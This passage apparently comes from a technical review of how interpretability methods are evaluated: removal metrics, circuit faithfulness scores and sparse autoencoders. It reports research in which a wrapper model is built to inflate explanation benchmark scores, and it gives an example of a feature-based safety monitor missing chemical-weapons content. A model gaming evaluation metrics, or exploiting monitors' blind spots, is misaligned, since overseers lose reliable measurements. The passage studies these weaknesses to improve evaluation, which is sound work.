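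Zhou and Shah tested the theorem's practical implications on RoBERTa, a language model trained here to classify film-review sentences averaging 19 words. They compared occlusion and SHAP with three other explainers. The *gradient* method scores each word by how sensitive the output is to the word's encoding, *integrated gradients* adds up that sensitivity along a path from a blank input to the real one, and *LIME* uses a fitted linear model. They also included random scores as a baseline and their own explainer, E*, which searches for the ordering of words with the largest comprehensiveness minus sufficiency.

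| Explainer | Comprehensiveness ↑ | Sufficiency ↓ | Top-word flip ↑ | Share of words deleted before a flip ↓ | Deletion rank correlation ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 10.5% | 54.5% | 0.162 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 16.9% | 39.6% | 0.369 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.369 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 26.4% | 40.6% | 1.000 |
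| E* | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.438 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.004 |

As the theorem requires, occlusion ranked first on top-word flip and scored exactly 1.000 on deletion rank correlation, where the runner-up scored 0.527. But it ranked behind LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients on comprehensiveness, so someone who saw only the deletion rank correlations would overestimate its advantage over other methods.

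Zhou and Shah also tried a sixth metric, a rank correlation based on inserting words instead of deleting them. Random scores did best on it, at 0.599, and they concluded that the metric was fundamentally flawed. Without the random baseline, the gradient method's 0.521 might have looked good.

Then they ran a test in which they knew the answer. They shuffled the labels, so that the original words no longer predicted anything, and planted new words that did. In one version they added a single word such as "excellent" or "terrible" to match the new label, and in another a whole sentence. In a third they replaced common words throughout the text, so that "a", "an" and "the", for example, all became "a" in negative reviews and "the" in positive ones. A model trained on these texts can only do well by using the planted words. If a text has n planted words, an explainer's precision is the share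 of the n words it ranks highest that are planted. Each cell below gives two precisions, first when they altered both classes and then when they altered only one. The last column averages all six results.

| Explainer | Added word | Added sentence | Replaced words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.91 / 0.51 | 0.70 / 0.77 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 / 0.60 | 0.60 / 0.70 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.62 |
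| LIME | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.72 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 0.54 | 0.79 |
| SHAP | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.61 / 0.75 | 0.65 / 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Occlusion | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.72 / 0.79 | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.72 |
| E* | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.67 / 0.92 | 0.60 / 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Random | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.25 / 0.24 | 0.27 / 0.28 | 0.20 |

Occlusion found a single planted word every time. On replaced words its precision was 0.40, the lowest of any real explainer and not far above chance. This is probably because, as in the three-input example, the inputs were redundant: a sentence usually contained several replaced words that all indicated the same label, so deleting one left others that still indicated it. Redundancy can't fully explain the result, because the words of an added sentence also overlap in meaning, and occlusion did about as well as LIME on those.

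### "Why not just optimise the metric?"

Zhou and Shah draw a general lesson that they call the *definition–evaluation duality*. Any metric can become an explainer, since one can search for the explanation with the best score. Any explainer can become a metric too. If d(x) is the list of scores that an explainer produces for x, then

m(x, e) = −‖e − d(x)‖

grades every other list e by its distance from d(x), and the explainer itself comes first. Nobody would accept such a metric openly, because adopting it amounts to declaring one's own method the best. Zhou and Shah call this "seemingly unjustifiable circular logic". Yet deletion rank correlation does almost the same thing for occlusion, and looks like an ordinary test.

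*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) had responded to problems of this kind by urging researchers to stop competing under unreliable evaluations. Zhou and Shah instead ask why, if comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation, anyone should use an explanation other than the one that scores best on them. E* is that explanation, or close to it. The fastest version of the search took 0.38 seconds per sentence and still outscored LIME, which took 4.75.

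Zhou and Shah considered the worry that a search would find unnatural explanations that exploit the metric. E* did well on metrics it had not optimised, and it stayed ahead when they scrambled its rankings with random noise. Those checks are weaker than they look, because they all delete words and so depend on the same principle. The planted words are a better check, because the evaluator knows something that the explainer has no access to. E* and LIME tie at 0.79 on that test. E*'s largest advantage over the other explainers came from sentences added to one class only (0.92, against 0.84 for LIME), a set-up that Zhou and Shah say matches the way comprehensiveness and sufficiency work. So optimising the metrics did no visible harm, but the extra comprehensiveness (0.740 against 0.682) did not improve average accuracy where the answer was known.

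Their question is still worth asking anyone who reports comprehensiveness as proof of faithfulness and then recommends some other explainer. An earlier experiment makes it harder to answer. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) included a method that draws sets of words at random and keeps whichever scores best. With the same computing budget, it beat LIME on sufficiency in nine comparisons out of ten, so a good sufficiency score evidently doesn't require any theory of what makes a word important.

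Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, apply the same idea to images. They train a network to rank pixels so as to maximise the area under the *insertion curve*, which tracks the model's output as the evaluator restores pixels from the most to the least important. They write that optimising this area is a principled approach, assuming that faithfulness in this sense is a desirable property. Their explainer also passes a test that doesn't depend on removing pixels, which scrambles the model's parameters and checks that the explanation changes. This rules out explanations that don't depend on the model, but many wrong explanations could still pass.

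### Higher scores from the same explanations

A second weakness of removal metrics is that they query the model on texts nobody would write. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited this by putting a small program, trained to tell whole reviews from fragments, in front of a film-review classifier. The program passed whole reviews to the classifier unchanged. It returned full confidence in the predicted class when given only the words an explanation had picked out, and none when given the review without them.

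The classifier's predictions on real reviews and the explanations for them stayed the same, but comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for explanations based on attention (the weights a language model puts on each word) and from 0.38 to 0.82 for LIME. For randomly highlighted words, it rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above LIME's original score of 0.38.

Users submit whole reviews and want to know how the combined system handles them. The metric may correctly describe how that system responds to fragments, but this helps users only if the response to a fragment shows how the model processes the full text, which the metric can't test.

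The behaviour of ordinary models on fragments may be just as uninformative as that of models designed to cheat. Hase and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on single words. To measure a word's importance, the evaluator replaces it with a blank placeholder, leaving only the placeholder as input. That input never appeared in training, so the model's response depends on accidents such as its random starting values. These accidents then affect every importance score and every score on the metric.

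They addressed this by adding copies of the training texts with most of the words blanked out, so that the model learns to handle gaps. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average. Comprehensiveness often fell much further, for example from 52 to 36 points for LIME on a set of yes-or-no questions. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs had made the metric easier to satisfy. However, some of the fall may reflect a real change in how the retrained models use words.

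*Label leakage* can also earn an explainer undeserved credit. Most popular explainers, including LIME and SHAP, explain one class at a time and give high scores to words that support that class. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, show that if this class is the true answer, the choice of words can reveal it. In their hypothetical example, a hospital note includes the phrase "denies chest pain", and a model given the full note puts the chance of readmission at 55%. If the patient was readmitted, an explainer applied to that outcome will give "denies" a low score. The remaining words mention chest pain, and on those words alone the chance might appear to be 80%. If the patient had not been readmitted, the explainer would have kept "denies". In both cases the selected words point to the true outcome, even though the full note leaves it uncertain.

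This counts as success under a metric based on how well the top words predict the true label. Jethani and colleagues prove that the selected words can predict the label better than the complete input does, and they observed this with many of the seven such methods they tested on heart traces, retinal photographs and discharge summaries. Errors in the scoring model could explain part of the excess, but methods that ignore the label showed much less of it. Using the model's predicted class instead of the true one prevents the leak on average. It can still make the prediction look more certain than it was, because the explanation omits the evidence against the predicted class.

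### What fills the gap

Anyone who removes an input has to either replace it with something or close the gap. Zhou and Shah deleted words without replacing them because that method is popular, and acknowledged that it can produce unnatural sentences. Hase and colleagues compared five options on ordinary models and found that accuracy after the same deletions could differ by more than ten percentage points, depending on the filler. Anyone who uses a filler assumes that it takes information away and adds none.

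In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter et al. (2026) note that the outcome of a removal test can change with the replacement value, the region removed or the order of removal. They treat the scores as complementary evidence about what a model relies on. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that the evaluator removes more information for some explainers' scores than for others, and it corrects for the expected information loss before comparing the explainers.

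A more drastic answer is to retrain the model on images that have gaps. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this procedure as ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The evaluator runs an explainer on every image in the training and test sets, removes the pixels it ranks highest, trains a new model on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. A large fall in accuracy counts in the explainer's favour. Since the new model was trained on images with gaps, their unfamiliarity should no longer explain the fall. Under this test, many popular explainers did no better than ranking pixels at random.

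*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) points out that ROAR itself assumes a good explainer will find everything in the image that is useful for the task, when the explainer's job is only to find what the model used. The two are the same if the model uses all the relevant information, but training doesn't guarantee that it will. Suppose x1 and x2 each reveal the label and a model relies on x1 alone. A correct explainer identifies x1, the evaluator removes it, and the retrained model uses x2 with no loss of accuracy. ROAR then gives the correct explanation a poor score, as Zhou, Booth and colleagues had warned. The 2018 paper had itself noted that accuracy might not fall until every redundant input was removed.

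Cai and colleagues identify a subtler problem with how ROAR handles negative scores. Part of a kite in a photograph may be even better evidence for another class, so the explainer gives it a negative score for "kite". ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so that part stays in the image and the retrained model can use it to recognise the kite. The researchers propose keeping the top-ranked pixels instead, and adjusting only the last layer of the original model rather than training a new one. This stays closer to the model under study and runs about 100 times as fast as full retraining with the top pixels kept.

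On three small datasets, the new test ranked integrated gradients first. The authors present this as confirmation of the test because, in theory, integrated gradients should win. But this validates the metric by its agreement with a method whose faithfulness is the open question. They also fill removed pixels with the same baseline that integrated gradients uses to represent absence, and argue that a different filler would introduce bias. This argument has some merit, since a score measured against one baseline may not hold for another. But if the baseline represents absence poorly, the explainer and the test will be wrong together. The test does not guarantee integrated gradients a high score, though. Integrated gradients scored 21.5 on one large image classifier but only 3.3 on another, which was close to random and lower than the authors had expected.

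Retraining also lets a model learn from the gaps. If an explainer blanks out the left side of a picture whenever the object is on the left, the new model can use the position of the gap to predict the answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a classifier on only the shapes of the removed regions. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier that saw the full images.

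They therefore filled each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which made the holes hard to detect. With this filler they could skip the retraining, which reduced the computing time to under 1% of what it had been. They named this method ROAD, for "remove and debias". The filler also made the test more consistent. With a fixed filler, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings of eight explainers, with a correlation of −0.01. With the new filler and retraining, the correlation was 0.61.

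Consistent rankings can still be wrong, and later work found a bias in both ROAR and ROAD. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred finished attribution maps. Blurring a map doesn't use the model, so it can't add information about what the model does, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78.

The shape of the removed areas seems to explain this. Song and colleagues removed half the pixels from bird photographs without using a model to choose them. A retrained classifier got 71% right when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed a single rectangle. Blurred maps lead to the removal of solid patches, which destroys more of the picture than removing scattered pixels. ROAD's filler may widen this gap, because averaging the neighbours of an isolated pixel nearly restores it.

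They also give a simple example in which an explanation that contains no information about the model gets the better ROAR score. The label is the result of one coin toss, and a second coin is irrelevant. An accurate explainer names whichever coin a given model relies on, which for some models is the second. An explainer that always names the first coin, without examining any model, scores better because ROAR then always removes the input that determines the label.

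### Removing a region that no attribution chose

ROAR, ROAD and the deletion metrics all use the explanation's ranking to choose which inputs to remove. Han and Kim (2026) write in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* that such procedures "presume the ranking is meaningful in order to evaluate it". They instead remove a region that heart specialists had outlined beforehand.

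The models estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat, from ultrasound videos. People usually judge an attribution map for such a model by its overlap with an expert's outline of the ventricle, which doesn't test whether the model uses the ventricle. Han and Kim tested that separately. They filled the outlined area with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the scan, because a black patch would itself be a signal, and recorded how much the estimate changed. They then did the same to a control region of equal area.

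| | VideoMAE model | R(2+1)D model |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the outline, relative to random maps | 3.55 | 4.20 |
| Effect of replacing the ventricle, relative to the control region | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Cases where replacing neither the ventricle nor the highlighted region moved the estimate | 62% | 13% |
| How well overlap picks out cases that depend on the ventricle (0.5 is chance) | 0.52 | 0.67 |

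The two models differ by 18% in overlap but by a factor of three in how much they actually depend on the ventricle. For the VideoMAE model, high overlap in a particular case did not indicate that the model had used the ventricle in that case. Han and Kim used a different attribution method for each model, so the gap in overlap may partly reflect the methods. They also looked for cases where a model relied on something outside the outline and the map correctly showed it, and found this in only 3% to 5% of cases.

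Because experts drew the region, a faulty attribution can't influence what gets removed. The test can be used only where someone can say in advance which region should matter, and its result still depends on how much the evaluator removes at once. The specialists had outlined the ventricle in two frames of each video. Replacing it in only those two frames had no more effect than replacing the control region, which would suggest that the VideoMAE model ignores the ventricle. When Han and Kim replaced it in all 32 frames, the effect was twice that of the control, because the model could no longer recover the missing information from the other 30 frames.

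## Circuits found and scored by the same ablation

Researchers also run removal tests inside a model. When they look for a circuit, they usually ablate parts of the model twice, first to decide which parts belong to the circuit and then to score it.

The most studied example concerns sentences such as "When Anna and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to". GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, continues with "Anna". Researchers call this task *indirect object identification* (IOI). GPT-2 gives every possible next word a raw score, or *logit*, so the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Tom" measures how strongly it favours the right name. Inside the model, each connection carries the output of one component to a later one. The main components are *attention heads*, which move information between words, and MLPs, which process the information at each word separately. A typical search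 goes like this (the numbers are invented):

1. Run the model on the sentence and record the logit difference, say 4.0.
2. Run it on a corrupted sentence with three unrelated names, and save the activity of every component.
3. Run the original sentence again, but put the saved value into one connection. If the logit difference falls to 2.5, that connection has an effect of 1.5.
4. Repeat this for every other connection, and keep those whose effect exceeds a chosen threshold. They form the circuit.
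5. Run the original sentence with saved values in every connection outside the circuit. If the logit difference is 3.6, the circuit recovers 90% of the original 4.0, which is its faithfulness score.

A program called ACDC automates the search by working backwards from the output. Since testing connections one by one is slow, other programs estimate the effects. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP), in the form that *MIB* gives, uses

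effect ≈ (a_u − a′_u) · ∂m/∂a_v.

Here a_u and a′_u are the outputs of the sending component u on the original and corrupted sentences, and ∂m/∂a_v is the sensitivity of the logit difference m to the input of the receiving component v. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages this sensitivity over several points between the two sentences.

Steps 3 and 5 perform the same operation on different numbers of connections, so every choice about that operation can enter twice:

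- **Replacement value.** Researchers can insert zero, the mean over many prompts, or a value from another prompt, which they call *resampling*.
- **Unit.** Replacing a component's whole output affects everything that receives it, while replacing one connection affects a single receiver.
- **Output measure.** The logit difference is one option, and the share of correct answers is another.
- **Prompts.** Someone has to choose the sentences that define the task and those that supply the replacements.

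In terms of the earlier definition, condition C is that the model still produces the output when researchers replace everything outside the circuit in a particular way. The shared assumption A is that a circuit that passes this test is the one the intact model uses.

In a LessWrong post on circuit metrics, Niels and Iván describe a toy model that shows how much the replacement value matters. Component A does the whole task, while two others always output +1 and −1, which cancel out. A researcher who zeroes one component at a time will keep all three, because zeroing either constant changes the sum. A researcher who resamples, replacing each component's output with its output on another prompt, will keep only A, because the constants are the same on every prompt. If each researcher scores their circuit with the ablation they used to find it, both circuits get a perfect score.

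In another of their examples, B1 does part of the task and suppresses a backup, B2, which takes over only when B1 is missing. A circuit that contains B2 instead of B1 gets perfect faithfulness because ablating B1 activates B2, even though B2 contributes nothing in normal use. A stricter test called *completeness* removes the same parts from the circuit and the full model and compares how much performance drops. It accepts only a circuit that contains both B1 and B2, so it rejects this circuit but also the one with B1 alone.

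### Changing one choice at a time

Kevin Wang and colleagues, who identified the IOI circuit in 2023, reported that it recovered 87% of GPT-2's logit difference. They searched for the circuit by resampling connections but scored it by replacing the outputs of whole attention heads with mean values, so their method and metric didn't share every ablation choice.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied how the circuit was scored. When they replaced connections instead of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100%, which means that the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Yet this version of the test best matched the circuit Wang and colleagues had specified, which was a set of connections at particular word positions. Resampling gave lower scores than using mean values, although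 the difference was not statistically significant for connections. Ablating at every word position, instead of only those in the specification, also lowered the score. Some combinations scored below 0%, which means that the circuit favoured the wrong name.

The score also depended on whether the percentage was calculated before or after averaging across prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues had averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores the other way. Scores on individual prompts also varied enormously, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. The average can therefore be near 100% even when the circuit matches the model poorly on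 many prompts.

Two other circuits were similarly sensitive. One completes the documentation of a computer function with the right variable name, and its score depended heavily on whether the researchers used mean or resampled values for the connections. The other recalls which sport a famous athlete plays. Its accuracy fell to zero with resampling, because the replacement values always came from a prompt about a player of a different sport and pushed the model towards that sport. This doesn't refute the original work on athletes, which aimed to find where the model recalls the fact, not to identify a full circuit.

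Miller and colleagues also compared seven earlier studies on six methodological choices, and no two studies matched on all six. The 87% therefore applies to the IOI circuit under one procedure. With another procedure, Wang and colleagues might have had much less confidence in the circuit or included different connections.

### Different ablations for different questions

However, two ablations can give a circuit different scores and both be correct. Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly determines the task. GPT-2 has to predict that the next word is a name, and then which name. Zeroing everything outside the circuit destroys both kinds of information, so the circuit can pass only if it makes both predictions. Using mean values from similar sentences instead preserves what those sentences have in common, including the cue that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to select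 the right name.

Miller and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny model compiled from a known program, which computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One of the model's connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input, so resampling leaves it intact and zeroing destroys it. An earlier study had used zero ablation to decide that this connection was part of the true circuit, but had tested three search programs that relied on resampling. None of them fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit as the connections needed under resampling, and adapted two of the programs to work on connections instead of whole components. All three programs then recovered it perfectly.

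The perfect result shows that the programs find what resampling picks out. It can't show whether resampling was the right way to define the circuit, because the answer key now uses resampling too. Resampling is a good way to find which connections matter when the position information is already in place, but not to find everything the program needs.

The argument can explain why zero and mean replacement disagree, but it hardly explains why the IOI score kept rising as Miller and colleagues computed the mean from more sentences. Computing the mean from 100 sentences instead of ten does not change the task GPT-2 is performing.

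### Scoring methods across circuit sizes

*MIB* tries to make comparisons fairer by fixing many of these choices in advance. It ranks search methods instead of individual circuits. Each method has to supply circuits of increasing size, from 0.1% of the model's connections up to all of them, so nobody can gain an advantage by choosing a convenient threshold. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)],

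where m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full model. If C_k is the circuit containing a share k of the connections, two summary scores follow:

- *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) = ∫ f(C_k) dk, where higher is better;
- *circuit–model distance* (CMD) = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, where 0 is best.

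The benchmark approximates both integrals from ten circuit sizes. A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they contained the whole model would get a CPR of about 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75. Random rankings of the connections got the same scores for GPT-2 on the IOI task, so the benchmark has a useful null baseline.

CPR rewards circuits that outperform the full model, while CMD penalises them. One version of EAP-IG reached a CPR of 3.20 on the IOI task with Google's Gemma-2, so its circuits had on average more than three times the full model's logit difference. That is a success for someone looking for components that help with the task, but such circuits describe the model's behaviour poorly.

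All the scoring uses the logit difference and resampling from a fixed partner for each prompt. Methods that search in the same way therefore start with an advantage. EAP had a better CMD with these resampled values than with mean values on all eleven combinations of model and task. For GPT-2 on the IOI task, its CMD was 0.03 with resampled values and 0.29 with mean values. *MIB* describes this as expected, because the search resembles the evaluation more closely. A private test set with new names guards against overfitting, but it uses the same ablation.

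The scores for the benchmark's one model with a known circuit don't depend on ablation. They measure how reliably a method ranks real connections above the others, with 1 as a perfect result. Here the order reversed, and EAP scored 0.78 with mean values and 0.73 with resampled ones. But this is only one model, and the best score, 0.81, came from a version of EAP-IG that used resampling. Measuring each connection's effect exactly, instead of estimating it, gave the best CMD on GPT-2's IOI task, at 0.02, but scored only 0.28 on the known circuit, below the 0.44 of random rankings. The researchers used fewer examples for this slow method, which may account for some of the low score. The method also tests connections one at a time, so it shares occlusion's weakness.

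### When the worse circuit scores higher

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, looked at what happens when a researcher already has two circuits of equal size and uses faithfulness to choose between them. They started from fourteen reference circuits. Four came from published analyses of pretrained language models:

- the IOI circuit, with 963 connections;
- a circuit that picks a year later than a given one, with 235 connections;
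- the documentation circuit, with 24 connections;
- a circuit that completes acronyms, with eight attention heads.

The other ten, with 72 to 587 connections, came from InterpBench, a collection of small models with built-in circuits.

They scored faithfulness on 100 prompts, using the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the full model's. Then they ran a behaviour test on 100 new prompts. They replaced everything outside the circuit with activity from three other prompts in turn, and counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model, including its mistakes. (For the year task they counted any later year as correct.) If F is faithfulness, with higher values better, and Q is the result of the behaviour test, a *misranking* occurs when

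Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B),

so that the circuit with worse behaviour, W, gets the higher faithfulness score.

In the first experiment, the researchers made variants of each reference circuit by swapping some of its parts for the same number of randomly chosen outside parts, without using a search method. With resampling, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of comparisons between variants of the four published circuits, depending on the task. Other replacement methods could do far worse. When the researchers swapped half the connections in the year circuit, the variants averaged 55.7% on the behaviour test, against 99.7% for the original. Yet with zero replacement, faithfulness ranked the variant above the original in 26 of 30 comparisons, even though a half-random variant is close to a null baseline.

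The second experiment used circuits from real searches. Geng and colleagues ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which learns by trial and adjustment which connections it can switch off. They ran each method 30 times on each of the fourteen tasks, with different random seeds, producing 1,680 circuits. Every circuit was the same size as the reference for its task. The table shows how often pairs of circuits from the same method and task were misranked.

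| Circuits compared | Resampled | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, four published tasks | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG, four published tasks | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC, four published tasks | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP, four published tasks | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |
| All methods, four published tasks | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| All methods, ten built-in circuits | 8.7% | 12.0% | 28.9% |

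Choosing at random would misrank slightly under half the pairs, since ties don't count as misrankings. On the published tasks, using faithfulness with zero replacement to pick the circuit with better behaviour was therefore not much better than choosing at random.

Resampling did best for all four methods on the published tasks, but the behaviour test also used resampling, so faithfulness measured with resampling would probably agree best with that test even if resampling were a poor way to isolate a circuit. Miller and colleagues' argument applies to the other two columns, because a circuit that scores well under zero ablation may be the answer to a different question.

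That argument can't explain the misrankings in the resampled column, where both tests used the same kind of replacement. Chance may explain some of them. Among the searched circuits for the published tasks, the median misranking involved a gap of 0.67 percentage points, which on most of these tasks is two answers out of 300, and only 36 of 959 involved a gap of five points or more. The two tests also measure different things, since a small change in probability can flip an answer and a large one can leave it unchanged. But the random-swap experiment produced 333 resampled misrankings of at least five points on the published tasks, and gaps that large aren't near-ties. Changing the output measure didn't remove the misrankings either, as they occurred in 16.4% of resampled pairs of searched circuits with the logit difference and 17.6% with a measure based on probabilities.

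Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the ablation itself. The parts inside a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the model, and replacing those signals changes what they compute. One circuit may be disrupted less than another without being a better account of the intact model. To test this, they took 100 persistent misrankings and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases they found a restoration that gave the better circuit the higher score, and it also worked on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough. But they allowed up to 50 attempts per case and didn't check how often a random disturbance of similar size would also reverse the order. The experiment therefore shows that the ranking depends on signals outside the circuit, but not that restoring these particular signals has more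 effect than a random disturbance would.

A researcher who searches and scores with the same ablation can therefore learn that the search found a circuit that works under that ablation. A good score isn't strictly guaranteed, because a search can fail, but it doesn't show whether the intact model works the same way. The behaviour test can't show this either, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, because a circuit can give the right answers by a different mechanism. In their tests on models with built-in circuits, EAP-IG's circuits agreed with the model more often on average than the built-in circuit did on nine of the ten tasks, and the two tied at 100% on the tenth. The margins were at most about 2.5 percentage points, but a researcher who chose by that test would usually have preferred a circuit found by the search to the one the model's builders had put there.

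## Dictionary features scored by reconstruction

A circuit search and its faithfulness test are two separate calculations, even when they use the same ablation. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers often report the same quantity that training reduced. In the standard version, training minimises the average over many activations x of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction loss, where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. The second is the sparsity penalty. The weights z on the dictionary entries can't be negative, so ‖z‖₁ is their sum, and researchers choose λ to set how much the penalty counts. Each dictionary entry has a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the entries longer and the weights smaller. Some newer designs drop the penalty and limit the number of nonzero weights directly.

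Researchers usually report the reconstruction loss as *explained variance*:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²),

where x̄ is the average activation. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the SAE does no better than guessing x̄ every time. The denominator doesn't depend on the SAE, so on any one set of activations, explained variance and the reconstruction loss rank SAEs in the same order.

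The case for SAEs starts from the *superposition hypothesis*, which says that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction. An activation is then the sum of the few features present. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a further premise, that optimising for both reconstruction and sparsity will make dictionary entries line up with the model's true features. In the earlier definition's terms, condition C is that the dictionary reconstructs activations accurately from few entries, and the shared assumption A is that a dictionary which does this consists of the model's own features. Explained variance at a given sparsity measures how well training achieved C.

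### When the wrong dictionary has the lower loss

Suppose a model has one feature for weapons, f₁, and another for chemical weapons, f₂. They are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and each has strength 1 whenever it is present. Chemical weapons are weapons, so f₂ never occurs without f₁. We can compare the true dictionary, {f₁, f₂}, with a wrong one, {f₁, g}, where g = (f₁ + f₂)/√2 is the sum of the two features scaled to length 1.

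| Text | Activation | True dictionary | Wrong dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a rifle | f₁ | 1 × f₁, penalty 1 | 1 × f₁, penalty 1 |
| About nerve gas | f₁ + f₂ | 1 × f₁ + 1 × f₂, penalty 2 | 1.41 × g, penalty 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so both have an explained variance of 1. If half the texts are about chemical weapons, the average penalty is 1.5 for the true dictionary and 1.21 for the wrong one. The wrong dictionary therefore has the lower loss for any positive λ, and it also uses fewer entries. No dictionary could reconstruct f₁ + f₂ perfectly with a smaller penalty than the wrong one does, because weights on entries of length 1 can't add up to less than the length of the activation, which is 1.41.

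Anyone inspecting the wrong dictionary would probably label its first entry "weapons" because it is active for rifles and knives. But it is inactive for nerve gas, so a monitor that relied on it would miss chemical weapons. Researchers call this failure *feature absorption*.

If f₂ sometimes occurred alone, the wrong dictionary would do worse, because it could produce f₂ only as √2 g − f₁, and the weights can't be negative. But a larger dictionary doesn't solve the problem. An SAE with three entries could hold f₁, f₂ and g, and its loss would be lowest if it used g whenever f₁ and f₂ occurred together.

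Real networks may well contain many such pairs. In the synthetic model Chanin uses to imitate language-model activations, about two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies in which a child feature can be active only if its parent is. Training also doesn't seem to settle on one dictionary. Chanin cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained from different random starts shared only about 30% of their features. Two such dictionaries could both be correct only if each captured a different part of a much larger set of features.

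### Known features, mostly missed

Korznikov and colleagues tested the premise on artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation was a 100-dimensional vector, made by adding about 20 features from a list of 3,200. The features occurred independently of one another, so the data contained no pairs like weapons and chemical weapons. Each SAE had the correct number of entries and the correct sparsity. They then looked for the dictionary entry closest to each true feature by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

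They compared four designs. TopK allows a fixed number of nonzero weights per activation, while BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold that each weight must exceed, and Matryoshka must also reconstruct activations using only the first part of its dictionary. When the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained roughly 70% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK had a dictionary entry with a similarity above 0.8 for just 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK found 99.9% of them.

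In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all of the recovered features were common ones, because the loss is an average over activations and a feature that appears once in 300,000 hardly affects it. This is a problem for safety researchers, who may be looking for something a model rarely does.

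TopK's 99.9% shows that the assumption can hold. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this result to TopK's strict limit, which leaves training less room to find alternative representations. They conclude that the advantage doesn't carry over to real language models, where half-random versions of TopK score nearly as well as trained ones. But that conclusion relies on metrics they criticise elsewhere in the paper, so TopK may still recover more real features than its rivals.

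Another of their experiments is kinder to explained variance. They ran the four designs at two sparsity levels on a synthetic benchmark with related features, and measured the average similarity between true and learned features:

| Design | Explained variance, sparser / less sparse | Average similarity to true features, sparser / less sparse |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 / 0.947 | 0.644 / 0.825 |
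| JumpReLU | 0.844 / 0.889 | 0.441 / 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 / 0.891 | 0.322 / 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 / 0.840 | 0.309 / 0.375 |

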